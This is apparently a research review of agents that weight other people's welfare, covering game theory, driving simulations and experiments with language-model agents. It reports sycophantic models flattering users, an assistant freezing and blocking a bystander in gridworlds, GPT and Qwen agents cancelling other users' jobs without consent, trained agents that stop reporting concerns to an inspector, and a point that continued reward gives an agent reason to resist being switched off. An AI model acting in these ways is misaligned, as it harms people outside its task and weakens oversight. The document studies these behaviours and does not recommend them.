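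Both inaction baselines also require the agent to predict what would happen if it did nothing, and they can miss harm when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where one idle step would cause a crash. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Vika proposes measuring change against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, so that it closes the door and stops at the light. The proposal also rewards the agent for every step on which its task remains done. If each step with the vase off the belt brings a reward of r and a penalty of λ × d for the change, the agent leaves the vase there as long as λ is below r/d. At higher values of λ, it never moves the vase, so the result is inaction instead of offsetting.

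*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections to this proposal. First, a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping its task done. Second, many tasks have no clear point of completion. Third, an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Lindner and colleagues concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

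An agent with a caring weight can also offset harm to one person with help to another. Suppose the robot could borrow one neighbour's ladder without asking, at a loss of 2 to that neighbour, and use it to mend another neighbour's roof, a gain of 6. The robot loses 4 by doing the work. The total for others rises by 4, so the robot takes the ladder at any weight above 1. The rule that others never lose as the weight rises applies to W as a whole, so any one person included in W may still lose.

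### Caring for one person at another's expense

The conflict is sharper when an agent weights people unequally, as when Alamdari and colleagues' robot protected a garden with a fence that made a passer-by walk further. Personal assistants are an extreme case, because their designers usually train them to serve a single user. If a plan benefits the user by g and harms a bystander by ℓ, an assistant that gives the bystander v times the user's weight will follow it whenever v is below g/ℓ, so an assistant with v = 0 will follow every such plan. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so raising the user's weight has the same effect on this choice as lowering the bystander's.

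Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested assistants that placed no weight on a bystander. Each five-by-five gridworld contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that can block people's way. The researchers measured each person's power as empowerment, the amount of information a person's actions carry about where that person will be a few steps later. Empowerment is zero for someone who will end up in the same place whatever they do.

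Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment, and others learned to help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43 | 49 |
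| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27 | 96 |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it built a narrow passage and stood in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. An assistant that estimates the user's empowerment already assumes in its estimate that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to intervene.

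Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for this kind of harm. The bystander ends up with less power if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for the losses to exceed anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other behaviour. How often the assistant chooses these actions depends on its objective, so a layout that offers many chances to harm the bystander does not necessarily meet the condition.

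The percentages also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs to go that way. This counts as taking power from the bystander because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, this one would have taken no power.

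As a remedy, Yang and colleagues gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's (v = 1). Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106 layouts, bystanders earned more reward and users earned less. Yang and colleagues tried no other weights, so the results don't show how much weight the bystander's empowerment could have had before the user's reward began to fall.

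Language models that people use for advice can have a similar bias. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models told 51 per cent of them that they were not at fault.

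Cheng and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to a more critical one, and 25 per cent more convinced that they were right. The flattering model also mentioned the other person less often. The experiment measured intentions, not what participants did afterwards, but being less willing to repair the relationship is presumably worse for the other person in the dispute.

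Participants still rated the flattering model's answers 9 per cent higher. If a designer used such ratings to estimate people's welfare, W would rise with flattery, and an agent that put more weight on W would flatter more. The absent person gives no rating, so their welfare would get no weight.

When several people have assistants, each assistant can affect people it doesn't work for. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 simulated researchers an agent each and a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such takeovers usually produced more valuable work in total than episodes of the same scenario without them, so the takeovers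 often helped the group even though they harmed the jobs' owners.

Such harm may also come from missing information rather than indifference to other people's users. In another of Paliskara and colleagues' tests, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. In 65 to 77 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, at least one assistant made a change that went against the request. Somebody had nearly always mentioned the request to the assistant that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases the message hadn't reached that assistant's working context by the time it acted.

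Paliskara and colleagues then reran episodes in which Claude assistants had failed to honour the request. Without changes, the reruns succeeded 45.5 per cent of the time with Opus 5 and 30.3 per cent with Sonnet 5. When the software blocked the final order until the assistant had read its messages, success rose to 73.1 and 62.3 per cent respectively, although nobody had changed how much the assistants cared about other people's users.

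## What changes when the others respond, or care as well?

When others respond to the agent, or have caring weights too, the agent's loss c and the others' gain b in the switching rule depend on what everyone else does. To predict what happens, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better on their own objective by changing only their own choice. Raising everyone's weight together can make the equilibrium better or worse for the group.

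### A prisoner's dilemma between caring players

Suppose that two players with the same caring weight play Albarracin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma once. As before, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner nothing. Each compares these scores:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |
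| Cooperating is better when | w is above 2/3 | w is above 1/4 |

Below a weight of 1/4, each player defects whatever the other does, and the pair earns 2 points in total. Above 2/3, each always cooperates and the pair earns 6.

Between these weights, each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. The players can therefore settle into one cooperating and getting nothing while the other defects and gets 5. The first looks self-sacrificing and the second selfish, although they care about each other equally. Anyone who inferred their weights from their behaviour would get at least one of them wrong.

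If nothing determines which player takes which role, they may choose at random. In a mixed equilibrium, each player cooperates with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Here it is (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which rises from 0 at w = 1/4 to 2/3 at w = 1/2 and 1 at w = 2/3. Cooperation can therefore increase gradually with w even between players who never make mistakes.

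### The crossover in simulation

In Albarracin and colleagues' simulation, where an agent weights its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ, choices are also partly random. An agent cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−4 × (5λ − 1 − p)))

where p is the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating, and the 4 determines how reliably it picks the better option. If two agents have the same λ and each estimates the other's behaviour correctly, p must equal the result of the formula, which gives a prediction for every λ. The last column shows how often both agents cooperated in the simulation, where they learned about each other from experience.

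| λ | Caring weight | Mixed equilibrium, no random errors | Prediction with randomness | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 100% | 55% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 83% | 83% |

The weight an agent needs in order to cooperate also depends on what it expects its partner to do. Albarracin and colleagues ran two sweeps of the agent's λ against a partner with a λ of 0.7, which nearly always cooperates. In one, both agents cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds when the agent's λ was 0.2 and in 73 per cent when it was 0.25. In the other, both cooperated in only 2 per cent of rounds at 0.2, 12 per cent at 0.3 and 47 per cent at 0.4.

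The formula reproduces the higher figures almost exactly if the agent always expects its partner to defect, and the lower ones if it always expects cooperation. An agent that underestimates its partner's generosity thinks the partner needs more help, so it cooperates at a lower weight. The transition point moved from about 0.25 to about 0.67 although the partner behaved the same way.

A caring agent loses heavily against a selfish one. An agent with a λ of 0.6, or a weight of 1.5, cooperated in almost every round against a partner that always defected. It earned nothing while its partner earned 5 points per round. It also predicted the defections almost perfectly, so better information would not have changed its behaviour. It cooperated because, under its objective, a gain of 4 points for anyone else outweighs a loss of 1 point for itself. Its loss raised the pair's total to 5 points per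 round, from the 2 they would have earned if both had defected.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting λ depend on what the agent infers about its partner. That would protect the agent, but it would raise the total only if the partner cooperated in response.

Some partners do respond, such as those playing tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move. At a λ of 0.3, an agent that considered only the current round cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner 47 per cent of the time, while an agent that also considered the next round did so 95 per cent of the time. Cooperating loses the agent at most 2 points now but gains it at least 3 in the next round, because the partner copies the cooperation. Even an indifferent agent should therefore cooperate if it looks one round ahead.

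At the same λ, mutual cooperation between two similar agents fell from 20 to 14 per cent of rounds when one of them planned three rounds at a time. Its partner barely reacted to what it had done in the previous round, so the planning agent gained little by cooperating.

### After you

In the prisoner's dilemma, a high enough weight leads both players to cooperate. In some situations, no weight does this, because the players need to do different things.

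Suppose two people meet at a narrow doorway. Going first is worth 2 and following is worth 1. If both go, they collide and lose 5 each. If both yield, nobody gets through and each gets 0. Let w be the weight each person puts on the other's payoff. When the other person yields, going scores 2 + w and yielding scores 0. When the other goes, yielding scores 1 + 2w and going scores −5 − 5w. At any weight of zero or more, each does best by doing the opposite of the other, so caring doesn't settle who goes first.

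If they have no signal or rule to rely on, they may again choose at random. When the other person goes with probability p, going scores (1 − p)(2 + w) − 5p(1 + w) and yielding scores p(1 + 2w). The two are equal when

p = (2 + w)/(8 + 8w)

| Caring weight of both | Each goes | Both yield | One goes, one follows | Both go | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 56% | 38% | 6% | 0.50 |
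| 1 | 19% | 66% | 30% | 4% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 14% | 75% | 24% | 2% | 0.52 |
| Approaching infinity | 12.5% | 77% | 22% | 2% | 0.50 |

People who care more about each other collide less often but spend more time waiting for each other. If they kept trying with the same probabilities until somebody moved, they would need 2.3 attempts on average at a weight of 0, 2.9 at a weight of 1 and 4.3 at a very high weight.

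The expected total is 6p − 16p², which is highest at p = 3/16, the value for a weight of 1. Two extremely altruistic people do no better than two indifferent ones. But even the highest total, 9/16 of a point, is far below the 3 points the pair would get from any rule that decided who goes first, such as giving way to the person on the right.

The formula applies to people with equal weights. In a mixed equilibrium with unequal weights, each person's probability of going depends, oddly, on the other's weight. If only one person became more caring, the other would go less often. Real people would probably go more often in that situation, because they would notice that the other person was being polite and go first.

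### Cars that make way

Drivers in merging traffic must also settle who goes first, but more of them are involved. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) simulated a motorway with four self-driving cars and about 20 vehicles that followed a model of human driving. Another vehicle tried to join from a slip road. If it found no gap, it hit the barrier at the end, so nearly every failed merge was also a crash.

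Toghi and colleagues trained the self-driving cars at many social value orientation angles between 0° and 90°. Crashes and failed merges were least common at intermediate angles.

They used the best angle for their other experiments. With all four cars at that angle, merges failed in 12.2 per cent of episodes. When the car in the best position to open a gap was altruistic and the other three were selfish, merges failed in 74.4 per cent, and the average distance vehicles travelled fell from 334 to 269 metres.

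This difference arises partly because Toghi and colleagues built the scenario so that no car could make room by itself. At the doorway, one person's yielding gives the other a reason to go, but on this motorway a car that slows down helps the merging vehicle only if the other cars make room too. A lone altruist therefore brings others almost no benefit, and c/b is very high. When the other three cars cooperate, b is large and a modest weight is enough for a car to slow down.

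It also mattered whom the cars cared about. When the four self-driving cars cared about one another but not about human drivers, a human-driven vehicle failed to merge in most episodes. When they cared about both, one car typically slowed down and changed lanes to open a gap, then moved back once the vehicle had merged. This delayed the traffic behind it, but on average both human-driven and self-driving vehicles travelled further than when the self-driving cars were selfish.

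The best angle could lie between the extremes for several reasons. Cars that all care a great deal about others may wait for one another, as people do at the doorway. At 90°, a car gets no reward for its own speed or smooth driving, so it has to learn from rewards for other vehicles, which it only partly controls. Even a single agent with a perfect policy produces the highest total welfare at a weight of 1, or 45°, so a measure of everyone's welfare should often peak between the extremes.

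Poots's results with a merging car support the explanations that don't depend on mutual yielding. The car also did best at 45° among the three angles tested, even though the drivers around it followed fixed rules instead of learning. A quarter of the drivers in the lane it joined were uncooperative. At 45°, at least one driver had to brake hard in 2 of 100 merges in light and medium traffic and in 5 of 100 in heavy traffic.

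The benefits of caring depend on how other drivers behave. In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) varied how aggressive the simulated human drivers were, for example by reducing their following gap from 3 seconds to half a second. The more aggressive the drivers, the more crashes altruistic cars prevented compared with selfish ones.

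Cars trained among cautious drivers did poorly among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think these cars had learned to rely on human drivers to make room. Cars trained among moderate drivers, or a mixture of types, adapted better.

### Why a car stops for a pedestrian

Crosato, Shum and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation*, trained cars to drive along a road that one pedestrian wanted to cross. They used angles of 0°, 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, equivalent to caring weights of 0, 0.36, 0.84, 1.73 and 5.67. A car's own reward included 40 points for reaching the end of the road and a 100-point penalty for a collision. The pedestrian's part of the reward was higher the faster the pedestrian crossed in front of the car, but lower if the car was very close.

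The selfish car accelerated to discourage the pedestrian from crossing, while the car at 80° slowed down early to let the pedestrian go first. The average minimum distance between car and pedestrian increased with the angle. None of the cars hit anyone in 2,000 test episodes, half of which involved a pedestrian who ignored the car. The selfish car stopped for these pedestrians too, because a collision would have reduced its own reward.

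No car waited forever either. The highest angle was 80°, so every car still had a reason to reach the end of the road. The simulated pedestrian also had no caring weight and crossed when the gap was long enough, so the two could not get stuck waiting for each other to go first.

The pedestrian's caution caused a problem during training. In Crosato and colleagues' first attempt, the cars became aggressive even at angles close to 90°. The pedestrian usually waited for the car, so the car rarely discovered that braking would let the pedestrian cross and earn the car a reward. Crosato and colleagues solved this by using a reckless pedestrian, who always crossed, for the first half of training. A car with a high caring weight can still behave selfishly if it has never seen how others respond when it gives way.

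Uncertainty can also make a robot stop, even if it doesn't care about others. In the freezing robot problem, a robot in a crowd is so unsure where people will walk that every path looks dangerous, and it stays where it is. Suppose a selfish car gets 40 points if it arrives, loses 100 if it hits somebody and so doesn't arrive, and scores zero if it waits. It will wait whenever it thinks every path has more than about a 29 per cent chance of a collision.

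Putting more weight on others' welfare can make a robot more likely to freeze. If the pedestrian would also lose 100 points in a collision, a car with a weight of 1 would stop at a risk of 17 per cent. But even a robot with a weight of zero would freeze if its risk estimates were high enough. To get moving, it needs better predictions, including of how people will step aside as it approaches. Two robots that keep yielding to each other may already predict each other perfectly well, but they need a rule about who goes first.

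### Who does the work?

In the game Clean Up, agents also have to divide the work of cleaning the river. Wei and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents to maximise the average of both agents' rewards, which amounts to a caring weight of 1. In all ten pairs, one agent did all the cleaning.

They compared these pairs with agents that also had a preference for equal outcomes. Such an agent maximises

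(α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

when both returns are positive. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. At lower values of ρ, extra reward counts for more if it goes to the agent that has less. Wei and colleagues used an α of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.2, and in nine out of ten pairs, both agents cleaned. In an easier version, where cleaning attempts never failed at random, both agents cleaned in six out of ten pairs.

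The fair-minded pairs cleaned about as much in total as the pairs that maximised the average, but earned 0.31 points per step between them instead of 0.18. This is surprising because agents that maximise the average should prefer whichever division of work earns more. The pairs that maximised the average had probably reached a point where neither agent could raise it by changing its behaviour alone. The preference for equality gave agents a reason to leave that point.

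In a further test, Wei and colleagues kept α at 0.3 and lowered ρ from 1 to −0.2. The total amount of cleaning hardly changed, but the agents shared the work and the rewards more evenly.

The agents' shares probably became so unequal at the highest caring weights because each agent valued an apple the other ate about nine times as much as one it ate itself. Each preferred to clean and leave the apples to the other, but if both did, nobody would eat. As at the doorway, one had to accept the favour, and in a long game the same agent could keep accepting it.

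Fairness made less difference in Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if agents pick too many. The agents don't need to divide up any work, only to limit how much they pick, and their rewards were already nearly equal. Making them more altruistic stopped them from exhausting the supply, whereas even a very strong preference for equality reduced the depletion without preventing it.

### Caring drivers on a congested road

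In a congestion game, a model of traffic, drivers choose routes and each road gets slower as more drivers use it. The game's price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total delay possible. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) gives a price of anarchy of 5/2 for selfish drivers when each road's delay grows in proportion to its traffic, but it can be higher when drivers care about one another.

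To see why, suppose three drivers each have a narrow street and a wide street leading to work. Driving along a narrow street takes 2 minutes times the number of cars using it, and driving along a wide street takes 1 minute times the number of cars using it. A driver can go direct, along their own two streets, or take a detour along the other two drivers' narrow streets and the next driver's wide street.

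If everybody goes direct, each journey takes 3 minutes. If everybody takes the detour, each narrow street has two cars and each wide street has one, so each journey takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes. A driver who then went back to the direct route would save 1 minute but add 1 minute to the others' total.

Every driver with a weight below 1 goes direct, whatever the others do. If the weight is above 1, they may all stay on the detour to spare one another a minute, making everybody's journey three times as long as necessary. Everyone going direct is still an equilibrium at these weights, but no driver has a reason to switch first.

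If the delay on the narrow streets is 1 + w minutes per car instead, drivers with a weight of w may all stay on the detour, whatever w is. Each journey then takes 5 + 4w minutes on the detour and 2 + w on the direct route, so the price of anarchy is at least

(5 + 4w)/(2 + w)

which rises from 2.5 at a weight of 0 to 3 at a weight of 1.

For weights between 0 and 1, this is also the highest it can be. If a driver joins a road that already has n cars and a delay of a minutes per car, the driver takes a(n + 1) minutes and adds a × n minutes to the others' total, so the driver's weighted loss is a × ((1 + w)n + 1). In equilibrium, no driver can reduce their weighted loss by switching to the route they would take in the best possible arrangement. Adding up this condition for all drivers, and using the fact that each road has a whole number of cars, shows that the total delay is at most (5 + 4w)/(2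 + w) times the lowest possible.

At a weight of 1, all drivers want the lowest total delay, and the arrangement that achieves it is always an equilibrium. But drivers who change routes one at a time may never reach that arrangement. The formula describes only the worst case, so it doesn't mean that caring drivers usually cause more congestion.

More altruism improves even the worst case in some networks. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers drivers who each choose a single road. If a share s are completely altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2s)/(3 − s), a bound that falls from 4/3 when all are selfish to 1 when all are altruistic. More altruism also improves the worst case in models where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, according to *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*.

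That improvement may disappear when altruistic and selfish drivers share the roads. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) studied altruistic self-driving cars among selfish commuters, on networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. In the worst case, adding altruists increases congestion. This worst-case harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic and vanishes as the share approaches zero or one. It is also larger when delays rise more steeply as roads fill up. A city that gradually replaced all its selfish drivers with altruistic cars would pass through the halfway point, where the potential harm is greatest.

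But the harm isn't inevitable. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) looked for conditions that guarantee an improvement when altruists join selfish drivers on networks of the same kind. Whether a mixture helps therefore depends on the traffic and the roads, as well as on how many drivers are altruists.

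## Do language-model agents show the same range?

A language model usually has no explicit weight on others' welfare that a designer could set or read. Developers train it to predict text and then to give highly rated answers, and neither objective includes such a weight. Researchers make a model act more or less altruistically by changing its prompt, its internal activity while it answers, or the reward it receives in training.

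All of these can make a model more generous, but its generosity in one game isn't enough to measure w, the weight it puts on others' welfare. For that, a researcher has to vary the model's loss c and the others' gain b, and find the ratio at which the model's choice switches.

### Describing a caring person in the prompt

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models a person's answers to Murphy and colleagues' six money-dividing questions and told them to act accordingly in a centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take three quarters of a pot, or pass, which adds 40 to the pot but lets the other player take the larger share next. The pot starts at 40.

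If a player expects the other to stop on the next turn, passing on the first turn loses the player 10 and gains the other 50, so it is worthwhile when the player's weight on the other's welfare is above 0.2. This threshold rises to 30/70, or about 0.43, on the second turn and to 90/130, or about 0.69, by the fifth. Caring agents should therefore pass more often than selfish ones, and all agents should become more likely to stop as the game goes on.

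The models mostly followed this pattern. They were less likely to stop when the prompt described a more prosocial person. The exception was the last turn of a version in which passing left both players with nothing. There, more prosocial profiles made the models slightly more likely to stop, as they should.

But the prompt also stated the person's social value orientation angle and what it meant, so the experiment shows that the models can work out how people who put different weights on others' welfare behave, not that the models have such a weight themselves. When Saponara and colleagues put the six questions to the models without a profile, the angles depended on the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. GPT-5.4 answered selfishly when it chose for itself and prosocially when it predicted someone else's choice. The angles also didn't predict how the models played the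 centipede game by default.

*IDEEA* (2026) compares prompts that only name a type of person, such as a "social-welfare-oriented" one, with prompts that state the person's decision rule, such as maximising everyone's total payoff. The paper treats the second kind as an artificial upper bound, because those prompts reveal the criteria used to judge the answers. A model that obeys the total-payoff prompt is following an instruction to act as if w were 1.

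*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how changing a single word in the prompt affects giving in the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave away 46 per cent on average with a neutral prompt, 49 per cent when described as a "generous" decision maker and 22 per cent when described as a "selfish" one.

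If every dollar is worth the same, no fixed weight produces these splits, because an agent should keep everything if its weight is below 1 and give everything away if it is above 1. Intermediate splits make sense if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, as with Bussmann and colleagues' batteries. For example, if the value of money is logarithmic, an agent with weight w gives away a share of w/(1 + w), and the three averages correspond to weights of about 0.87, 0.96 and 0.28. The model may instead be following a rule about fair shares, in which case it has no such weight.

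### Which models accept a loss for the group?

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 residents each. A resident's utility is highest when the neighbourhood is exactly half full, and it falls less when the neighbourhood is fuller than that than when it is emptier. They prompted the agents to consider both their own utility and everybody's total utility, but left them to decide how much weight to give each.

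The table shows the results when agents couldn't send messages. A helpful move raised the total without benefiting the mover, and a harmful move lowered the total without hurting the mover.

| Model | Helpful moves | Harmful moves | Final total, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.3% | 14.5% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 54.5% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 100% |
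| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 22.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues call the last three models "altruistic optimizers", but an agent needs to put only a small weight on others' welfare to behave like one. An agent that moves from a neighbourhood of 30 people to one of 20 loses 0.06 units of utility, while the others gain a total of 1.38, so the move is worthwhile at any weight above about 0.04. An agent that moves from a neighbourhood of 20 to one of 25 gains 0.18, while the others lose a total of 1.26, so it should stay at any weight above about 0.14.

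The experiment therefore separates models that ignore the group from models that give it at least a little weight, but it can't show which models would make a large sacrifice. Some of the helpful moves also required no sacrifice from the mover, and the number of moves may have been small, since Gemini's percentages are consistent with a total of only 13.

When agents could post and like messages on a shared board, helpful moves rose from 0 to 22.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 2.7 per cent for o1-mini. They stayed at zero for o3-mini and fell to 6.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. The same model can behave as if it placed a different weight on others' welfare depending on what other agents write.

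### Amplifying altruism inside the model

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as the model processes text. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, had Qwen 2.5-7B respond to 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with instructions to be altruistic and sometimes with instructions not to be. They used the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction associated with altruism. They then added β times this direction to the activations of one layer while the model played six games, trying values of β from −5 to 5.

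In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 without steering and up to $55 at a steering strength (β) of 3. If the value of money is logarithmic, this corresponds to a rise in the weight on others' welfare from about 0.18 to 1.2. But the average could come from a mixture of very generous and very selfish answers. β also doesn't convert to this weight at a fixed rate, so a strength of 3 doesn't mean that the model gives up $3 to bring somebody else $1.

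At high steering strengths in either direction, the model's answers became more alike, its stated reasons stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Sun and Zhang therefore concentrated on strengths between −3 and 3. These failures limit how much of the range steering can reach. A gridworld agent with a weight of 10 still plans competently, but a very strongly steered model may act strangely because it no longer functions properly.

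Steering away from altruism had weaker effects. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below that it offered more money again in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. If so, lowering β doesn't move the model along a single scale towards w = 0.

The model's words also changed more than its actions. In one game, it had lost another player $100 and could pay some of it back. Between steering strengths of 0 and 5, another model's ratings of its altruism tripled, but its payments rose by only half. When Sun and Zhang steered it towards forgiveness instead, it sounded more forgiving in several games but made less forgiving choices.

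Zhang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a more selective method, which isolates the internal features that differ most between generous and selfish prompts. In a trust game, where a player decides how much to invest with somebody who may not return it, the model invested 16 per cent of its money without steering, 43 per cent with generous steering and 3 per cent with selfish steering. The steering barely changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model produce larger numbers.

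Two results suggest that the steering amplified fairness rather than a weight on others' welfare. In the dictator game, generous steering moved the model towards an even split, not towards giving everything away. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Generous steering made the model demand a larger minimum offer as the responder. An agent with any positive weight on the other player's welfare would accept every offer, because refusing hurts both players.

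A model's expectations of others can affect its behaviour as much as its concern for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent's expectations moved its transition point. Sun and Zhang found a separate direction for how altruistic the model expects other agents to be. It overlaps only partly with the direction for the model's own altruism, so steering one may not control the other.

### Training on a shared reward

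In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of a chief executive and up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. Every member received the same credit for the team's total reward, whoever had earned it, which resembles a caring weight of 1 towards teammates. They tested the model at ten points in training, from step 50 to step 200, but didn't vary that weight. Their results therefore show how a fixed collective reward carries over to new situations, but not how a higher weight would change the model's behaviour.

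One test was a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a pot that benefits everybody. On average, players contributed 49 per cent of their money at training step 50, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and 51 per cent at step 200. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent throughout.

In the usual form of this game, c and b stay constant, so an agent that has a fixed weight and considers only the current round should contribute everything in every round or nothing at all. But Avalon-M1's agents gave generously at first and then gave less. In 71 per cent of runs from step 150 onwards, no agent contributed in the final round, compared with 23 per cent at step 100.

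The agents also became more cautious in a stag hunt, where the risky choice pays off only if at least six of the eight players make it, and the safe choice pays a guaranteed amount. The share who took the risk fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. In their reasoning, the agents mentioned self-interest no more often than before, but they discussed the guaranteed payoff more. This change needn't mean that they cared less about others, because an agent that expects the other players to choose safely can't expect to help anyone by taking the risk alone.

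A test with two rival teams gives more evidence of whom the agents cared about. Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, use them to harm the other team, or put them into a pool that benefited all eight agents. The agents used 56 per cent of their tokens to harm the other team at step 50, as agents with a negative weight on its welfare would. That share fell to about 2 per cent by step 150 and was 10 to 12 per cent near the end. The agents kept most of the tokens they had stopped using for harm or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1 per cent of their tokens into the common pool. Unless the pool returned very little, their weight on the other team's welfare seems to have risen from below zero to near zero.

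In the test of self-sacrifice, eight crew members are trapped with too little air, and six can survive only if the other two leave and die. Enough of them left in all 270 runs up to step 190. At step 200, the crew failed in 2 of 30 runs. In those two runs, they drew lots, most of those chosen refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

This test is less demanding than it sounds. If somebody else would go instead, a crew member who leaves gives up their own life to save one other, which is worthwhile only if their weight on others' welfare is above 1. If nobody else would go, the crew member would probably die anyway, so they give up little by leaving and save six others. Once two have left, a third death saves nobody, so no weight can justify it. These unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. The early model's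 extra sacrifices were therefore due to poor coordination rather than greater concern for others.

The agents kept avoiding harm to people outside the group, but often did less to prevent it. In a scenario where they could take control from a human committee, none did so in 300 runs. At step 50, at least one agent reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 onwards this happened in at most 7 per cent of runs. Reports also nearly disappeared in a scenario about a cyberattack, while in one about an unsafe product they fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded agents for telling outsiders.

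### One agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, each serving one user, with a single coordinator that serves all the users. The agents in the teams could send each other messages. In principle, each of them gives the other users no weight, while the coordinator gives every user equal weight. The table shows the scores of two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible result.

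| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent each | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Queue for merging code | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic appointments | 71 | 84 | 65 | 74 |

In a fourth setting, group meals and trips, the coordinator met a user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

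These gaps don't measure the effect of caring, because the coordinator also has all the information in one place and doesn't have to wait for anyone. Many of the agents in the teams did nothing, which helped neither their own users nor anybody else's. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66 to 10 per cent as the number of agents grew from 4 to 16. If the agents had simply ignored the other users, they should have rushed to claim the computing budget.

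In the clinic, an agent had to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient, then rebook the displaced patient. When Opus 5 agents missed a patient's deadline, they had most often booked that patient for a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Sonnet 5 agents tended to offer a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department.

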